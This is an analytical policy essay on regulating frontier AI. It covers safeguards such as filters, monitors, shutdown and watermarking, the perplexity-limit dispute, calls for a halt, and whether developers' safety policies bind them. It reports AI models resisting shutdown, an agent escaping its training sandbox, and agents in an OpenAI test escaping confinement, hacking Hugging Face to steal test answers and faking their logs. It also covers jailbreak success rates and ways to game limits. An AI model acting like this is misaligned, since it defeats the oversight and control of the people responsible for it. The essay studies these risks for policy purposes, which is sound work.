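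Testing is less satisfactory. It can show that defences are inadequate, but a hired attacker's failure to get in is only weak evidence that they would stop a state agency, which would have more people and more time. Banks and military networks have the same difficulty, but governments regulate their security anyway.

A security rule also does nothing about models whose developers publish the weights. These models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*, a November 2025 update to the scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Even perfect security might therefore delay malicious users' access to a dangerous capability by only a year or so, unless the law also restricts publication.

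### Shutdown capability

A shutdown mechanism acts on the machines that run a model, so an engineer can build one without understanding the model. The mechanism is easy to define for copies that the developer controls, and an inspector can time a shutdown drill.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) escaped from the isolated environment where it was training. The company described the pause as costly. The pause shows that a developer can halt its own work when it decides to, but not that it could recall a copy of a model running on someone else's machines.

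Shutdown is harder to ensure when a model resists it. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some leading models interfered with shutdown in its experiments. A mandate based only on shutdown drills would therefore give useful but limited protection. That protection is still a reason to require a shutdown mechanism, because a company without one could not quickly stop even a model that did not resist.

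### Filters against dangerous requests

Researchers have better data on filters than on most other safeguards. A filter is usually a smaller model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attacks on a model with and without filters. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight stages of the challenge within a week.

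Persistence matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries get past models' safeguards about half the time, though developers' figures have been improving. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067*

In a test that allowed one try per attack, the safeguard would therefore hold about 93 percent of the time, close to the 95 percent refusal rate that China's standard for generative AI requires. A developer would have to cut the success rate of each try to about one in 1,000 to keep the attacker's chance of success over ten tries to 1 percent. A pass mark means little unless the rule also fixes the number of tries and the skill of the attackers.

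A regulator could write such a rule for biological weapons now. It might require that a team of specified size and expertise, given a set number of hours, fail to extract a complete answer to any question on a confidential list. It could also cap how many legitimate biology questions the model refuses. However, a passing result would soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, and they see some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them. A performance standard with frequent retesting therefore suits this safeguard much better than an order to install a particular filter.

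Filters of this kind also fail completely on models with published weights, because a user can run the model without them. Developers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but other researchers reversed the effect by training the models further on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand seems to last longer. Bengio and colleagues think it may work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against offensive text, which is encouraging for a law about catastrophes. But these datasets are so large that nobody can be sure they have removed it all.

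### Monitoring of AI agents

An agent may take thousands of actions without a person watching, so developers use monitoring software, often another model, to look for signs of trouble. A law could easily require a developer to run every action by agents it uses internally through a monitor and to keep the records, and an inspector could check both.

Specifying how good the monitor must be is harder. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only about ten would be real. The rule must set both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, because a company could meet the first alone by flagging everything and the second alone by flagging nothing. It must also require staff to deal with the alarms. Evaluators have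 to plant dangerous actions to measure the detection rate, but no one knows how closely these resemble the actions of a model trying to avoid notice.

Some monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers this method increasingly unreliable as models improve, according to SiliconANGLE. A statute that specified this method might therefore become outdated, but a requirement for monitoring of every action would not.

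Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a measure of how well people can oversee and interrupt the company's agents, and letting outside evaluators working inside the company check such figures. If several developers did this for a year or two, a regulator would have data to set a minimum. Disclosure would then lead to a specific rule, much as California's working group hoped.

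### Marking of AI-generated content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to make sure the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solution must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the user's material.

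The difficulty of watermarking text shows why the legislators allowed for feasibility. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before the model writes each word, then nudges the model towards one half. In 200 words, ordinary writing would contain about 100 of the favoured words. Marked writing might contain 140, and ordinary writing would reach that by chance less than once in ten million passages. But if someone rewrites three-quarters of the marked words, the expected number falls to about 110, which ordinary writing reaches about 9 percent of the time, so a detector could no longer confidently tell the two apart.

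Bengio and colleagues found that developers mark AI-generated content inconsistently, and that people can remove, forge or degrade the marks with relatively simple techniques. Forgery may be the worse problem, since someone could put an AI mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Marks still help identify AI content shared by the many people who never try to remove them, and help researchers trace how AI content spreads.

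The EU's wording guards against locking providers into an obsolete method, because the standard rises as the technology improves. But it also makes the duty uncertain, because a provider whose marks disappear after light editing can argue that nothing better was feasible, and a regulator then needs enough expertise to disagree. So a legislature can mandate a feature before the technology is mature, but only by leaving much of the requirement's content to experts. The example is also of limited use for the disasters that frontier laws address, since marking a video does not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

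### Training a model to have good aims

The other safeguards limit what a model can do or what happens to it. Many researchers would prefer a model that is not inclined to cause harm. The premise that best practice is unknown is best supported for this approach.

Anthropic has had some success in reducing misbehaviour through training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give people advice on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a separate test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score, but separate audits of its behaviour found no such improvement.

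That last result is a problem for anyone drafting a mandate. The obvious rule would require developers to train their models on examples of the behaviour the law forbids, and then test for it. A developer could comply and pass the test, yet have a model that behaved no better in situations the test didn't cover. The training that worked was less direct, and a legislature would probably not have thought of it.

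The successful result may not hold for newer models either. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies what happens inside models), judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May result that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but it suggests that researchers cannot yet predict which kinds will.

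Training can also spread bad behaviour in unexpected ways. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They add that developers have trouble even specifying the behaviour they want across all the situations a model will meet. Legislators would have the same trouble writing a statute. They could require a company to investigate its models' aims and report what it finds, but they have no known method to prescribe.

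### The dispute over perplexity

A numerical measure of how dangerous a model is would solve many of these problems, because a law could set a limit on it without naming any safeguard. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a candidate, and the reaction shows how hard it is to find such a measure.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggest perplexity as a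 measure, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose that the next three words of a passage are "the cat slept", and that the model had given those words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as their turns came. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The cube root of that, because there are three words, is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. In general, for *n* words (or pieces of words):

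*perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss, and a lower loss is better. In the example, the loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier. He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The better the model predicts, the more intelligence those techniques can harness. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his figures for loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and a limit set at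 0.70 would at least be precise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

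| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a similar mismatch over time, because OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

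Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, explains that a developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no drawback. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of giving models the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

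A developer could game a perplexity limit by making a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing its ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but a developer could be subtler. If OpenAI's figures are natural logarithms averaged over pieces of words, a model with a loss of 0.76 could assign a probability of one in a billion to one piece in every hundred. Its loss would rise to about 0.96, nearly as bad as GPT-3.5's, but it would lose very little ability. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to recover any hidden ability.

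They would still support a limit. They think companies would probably notice gross cheating and improve the standard, and that a measure that misses reinforcement learning is incomplete but not harmful. They also think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test text, which would address the complaint that each company now measures loss on its own data. They are probably too relaxed about the harm, because if Kaplan is right about where companies would redirect their effort, an incomplete limit could make the remaining risk worse.

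Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additional measures are more closely tied to the danger but harder to measure precisely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. A regulator would have to choose between an exact number that misses much of the risk and better measures that experts would dispute.

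The law already relies on a proxy with similar faults, the number of operations used to train a model. Faisal reports an Anthropic disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as California's SB 53 does, the models below that number are not frontier models under that law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same number and would let officials raise it but not lower it. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect the pretraining improvements that made it possible to train such models with fewer operations.

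Kaplan's analysis suggests that a law could use perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, as one of several triggers for closer inspection. According to Kaplan, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so a model with very low loss is almost certainly powerful, but one with higher loss may be powerful too. The law should therefore not treat a model as safe because its loss is above the trigger level.

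### Whether the premise proves too much

The usual argument for flexible law is that companies should choose their own safeguards because nobody knows what makes a frontier model safe. Critics can reply that if nobody knows, a developer cannot specify it in its safety policy either, and there is reason to doubt every safeguard the developer chooses.

Defenders of flexible law have a good answer as long as models are weak. A developer that can show its model is not dangerous does not need to know how to control a dangerous one. It can test whether the model gives useful help with a pathogen and, if the model fails badly, release it with few precautions. The developer can learn one model's limits without a general theory of safety, which nobody has.

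That answer has become weaker. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that leading companies justify releases partly by putting an upper limit on a model's risk, and that they are running out of tests that can support such a limit. Once a model passes every test of a dangerous skill, those tests can no longer show that it lacks the skill. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released models with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models could help people make biological weapons. The upper limits are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested, which has become more common, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the February edition of the international report.

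Developers then have to rely on their safeguards, and the quality of the evidence that these work depends on the danger. For weapons advice, a company can report how many attackers failed, for how long, and what the filters missed. This doesn't prove that the safeguards work, but outsiders can examine the evidence and dispute it. No comparable measurement exists for a model that might deceive its developer, and companies' published plans for loss of control are correspondingly thin. The objection therefore succeeds against only some parts of a safety policy, and it is strongest where the potential harm is greatest.

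Requiring a company to write a policy can still be worthwhile in those areas, because having to explain its reasoning may show the company, and the public, that it has none. But SB 53 would let the company release its model after disclosing that it had no reasoning to give.

### The case for stopping

Some people conclude that companies should not build such systems until somebody knows how to make them safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would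 kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to halt the work that leads to it.

The argument for stopping is partly that not knowing whether a system is safe is a reason not to build it, as in Russell's comparison with nuclear power. It is also that capabilities are improving faster than the science of controlling them, and stopping would give that science time to catch up. On this view, if development continues, companies will reach systems that could escape control before anyone can tell whether a safeguard would hold, and a mistake at that point might be permanent.

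Pachocki, who works in the industry, conceded in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favours slowing down, not stopping. In a passage from the same month, quoted by Willison (2026), he says the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and countering rogue agents, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI also cites scientific discovery and new treatments as reasons to keep building.

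The defensive argument depends on who else would continue developing AI. If one country stopped alone, it would give up the benefits and the means of defence while the danger grew elsewhere. If every country stopped, there would be fewer dangerous systems to defend against, though criminals could still misuse existing ones. Most advocates of a halt want an international agreement for this reason. They have not shown that governments would accept one. But critics who call a halt infeasible, as Amodei does, are making a political forecast, and some of them run companies whose support would make a halt more feasible.

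Another objection is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Kutasov and colleagues got their results with older Claude models, so a halt to new training would not have prevented that work, and researchers can still learn plenty from existing models. But nobody could confirm that a method worked on a more capable model without training one. A halt that required complete proof before it was lifted might therefore never end. Lifting it in small steps, with a stop after each, could provide some of the missing evidence.

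A halt that covers training but not research also lets companies accumulate improvements to use when it ends. Suppose that capability normally rises by one unit a month, and that companies stop training for 12 months but keep improving their methods. When the halt ends, they catch up with the old trend in four months. A capability due in month 8 then arrives in month 14, six months late, but one due in month 16 arrives on time. During the catch-up, progress is four times as fast as normal, so society has a quarter of the usual time to react to each step. Larsen and colleagues think this is worth accepting if the time gained is more valuable than the time lost later, and they also want limits on improvements to training methods. Such limits would be much harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs.

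Even a halt would need a specification. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an international authority should monitor anyone holding more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Inspectors can count chips, but as companies learn to train strong models with less computation, any fixed limit will let them train stronger models without being monitored. A condition for ending the halt is even harder to specify. Requiring "broad scientific consensus" avoids naming a test, but governments would have to decide which scientists count and how much disagreement to tolerate, with enormous sums of money depending on the answer.

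These difficulties weaken the case for halting all frontier development indefinitely more than they weaken the case for stopping particular models. If a developer can show neither that a model lacks a catastrophic capability nor that the safeguards would contain one, the developer's safety policy cannot supply the missing evidence. Whether the model should go ahead anyway depends on who bears the burden of proof, and legislators can decide that without knowing how to build a safe model.

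## Whether published policies bind the companies that write them

Laws such as SB 53 leave the choice of safeguards to each developer, so they reduce risk only if publishing a policy makes a company do something it otherwise wouldn't. The threat of a legal penalty could do this most directly, since California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own policy. Customers, investors and job applicants might also think less of a company that broke its word. Staff worried about a launch could cite the policy in internal arguments and report managers who ignored it. Outsiders could compare companies and embarrass the weaker ones into catching up. Lawmakers could learn from the policies and reports what companies can do, and then require it.

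Most of these pressures depend on how specific the policy is, because nobody can penalise or shame a company for breaking a promise so vague that any conduct would satisfy it.

### What twelve companies promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the policies first and two others checked their work, and the paper explains all 780 scores.

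The criteria carry different weights, but the four areas they fall into count equally. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the 12 | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
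| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could promise far more just by adopting provisions that others have already written. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could learn from the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the imaginary company would score only 39 percent on risk analysis, probably more because the science is lacking than because companies are reluctant.

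Anthropic's score of 34 percent measures its written policy against a benchmark that the researchers deliberately made demanding, not what the company did or how safe it is. A company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high, while a company with careful practices and a terse policy scores badly. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other evidence, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

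For a law that penalises broken promises, the wording of a policy matters more than its total score. No company scored above 50 percent for promising to halt development if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI promised to halt at its most dangerous capability level but left its leadership free to accept remaining risks. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, so it would not break its word by leaving the system running. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent, and most companies that addressed the subject described research they hoped to do.

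Several companies measured their risk against their rivals'. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply to a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also allowed for comparisons with competitors. If two companies may each relax a safeguard once the other's is weaker, a small reduction by one permits a further reduction by the other, and both can end up with poor safeguards without breaking their policies.

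Two companies revised their policies during the study, and both weakened them without a clear explanation. In a February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards and set specific capability thresholds. In July, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final policy, published in August, had no such thresholds and no promise of outside testing. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially sped up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. In the new version, it kept "substantially" but dropped the number, and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

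Stelling and colleagues note that a company might weaken its published policy while improving its private practices. Those improvements would not help the attorney general, who can enforce only the promises that remain in the policy. The paper concludes that the policies, as written, are more useful to companies still working out how to manage risk than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

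### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has revised it more openly than most companies have revised theirs. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to the wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards for the next level are not ready in time.

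| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an extreme emergency. |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | The exception grows to cover rivals with weaker safeguards. |
| March and May 2025 | 2.1 and 2.2 | The promise and the exception remain. Anthropic first applies its ASL-3 safeguards in May. |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | The promise to pause disappears. Regular risk reports and a list of public goals replace it. |
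| April and May 2026 | 3.1 to 3.3 | Three further revisions. |

The exception made the promise weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the 2023 exception applied only if something like a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

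Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Protecting model weights against state-level attackers, the fourth of RAND's five security levels, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also replaced a threshold for automated AI research. Under the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is met when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

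Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the changes. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, since RAND judged the top security level "currently not possible".

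These reasons reflected a worry that less careful developers might take the lead if Anthropic paused and others didn't. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Williams and Freund, the company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause.

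Critics answered that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, worrying that Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

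They ended up more positive because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. The risk reports are a real addition, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally and explaining why it decided to go ahead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable.

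Nobody knew in 2023 how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a policy that ignored this problem would have become unrealistic. The old policy also seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better filters to meet its own ASL-3 standard. This is the best evidence that a voluntary policy can produce a safeguard, although the claim comes from the company itself.

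But the changes look more like those of a company that relaxes its standard when meeting it becomes a burden. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and withdrew promises about ones it had not. It tightened its reporting requirements but loosened or removed the main requirements that could have stopped a launch. It made these changes as its models were approaching some of the policy's thresholds. A voluntary policy can get a company to spend money on safety when it can afford to, but Anthropic weakened this one when keeping it risked losing ground to competitors.

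Anthropic's later conduct complicates the critics' case. In late 2026, it postponed training its next model on safety grounds, even though its policy no longer promised a pause. A company may do less or more than it promised, so its written policy is a rough guide to its behaviour.

### Promises without a penalty

Companies have a mixed record of keeping other voluntary commitments. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety policies. The 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored had done so, but six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. xAI said it would share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

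*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was a little over half overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with a low score may have kept its promises without saying so. Even then, a promise that nobody can check puts very little pressure on the company that made it.

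Reputation has not stopped companies from backing away from their safety commitments. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, which rates nine leading AI companies, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly doing so. Reputation works better when customers care about the promise and can easily switch to a competitor, but most people who use a chatbot have probably never read its developer's safety policy.

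Comparison with rivals worked well at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months, and 11 companies had followed by 2026. Some also built filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons. But companies seem to adopt a policy more readily than they copy the best provisions of other policies, since otherwise the median score would be closer to 54 percent. Companies could now also copy each other in weakening their policies, as Williams and Freund fear.

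Staff have put pressure on their employers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety. These protests were about the speed of the whole industry, and they are not evidence that anyone used a published policy to stop a particular launch. If someone did, outsiders might never know, because it would look like an ordinary delay.

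Employees who want to report a breach need protection. Only four of the 12 companies scored 75 percent or more for encouraging staff to speak up. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous channel, but late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer outside that group may see a violation as clearly as a safety specialist but has less reason to risk reporting it.

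Bengio and colleagues concluded in the February 2026 edition of their international report that the effect of safety policies is uncertain. That finding is fair, and a firmer one will be hard to reach, because nearly all the leading developers have a policy, which leaves no good comparison group, and the disasters that the policies are meant to prevent are too rare to count. Researchers could learn more from companies' internal records of decisions, such as how often a policy delayed a release or made managers pay for a safeguard they had planned to skip, but companies rarely publish those records. Until they do, legislatures have little reason to rely on safety policies alone, though the finding is no reason to abandon them.

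### SB 53's first year

SB 53 was supposed to make companies' promises legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* argued that the law would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause.

SB 53 would probably not have stopped Anthropic from removing its promise to pause. To comply with the law, Anthropic had published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. A company that divides its promises this way can put the ambitious ones in the voluntary document, where the state is least likely to enforce them. Even if the promise to pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic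 could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its policy but lets it change the policy.

The first alleged breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's policy called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it released with the model.

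OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and published its interpretation alongside the product in question. It may well have been right about what it originally meant, but an outsider could not have known that from the policy. The dispute shows how much a company gains from unclear drafting. In a contract case, a court might read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, but nobody knows whether a California court would treat a safety policy that way. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

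Even a proven violation would cost little. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. If following its policy would delay a product by a week, and the delay would cost 1 percent of that week's revenue, complying would cost the company almost $2 million, compared with a penalty of at most $1 million. Violating the policy would cost more than following it only if a court counted many violations or the company's reputation suffered enough.

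The law's reporting duty had a harder test in the summer. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models' agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reports. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

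*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary by Arnold and Llerena (2026), explains why SB 53, a law about catastrophic AI risk, arguably did not require a report of such an incident. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

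Arnold and Llerena thought the test condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had set out to measure hacking rather than escape. They were less sure about deception, because nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide. They thought higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest to establish. They also noted that officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it shows a catastrophic risk, but the law requires the developer to send those details only if it does.

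On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer, so some of the best evidence against the state's conclusion came out after the state had announced it.

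The investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. None of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

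Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in effect for a little over seven months. Her remark is a serious criticism of a system that relies on published documents, because officials can see that a company has posted a policy but must investigate to find out whether the company follows it.

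California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did open an investigation into OpenAI. At the end of September, he announced that he had subpoenaed the company for information and was monitoring the industry's compliance with Californian law more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of obstructing the state's investigations and lacking proper safeguards (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

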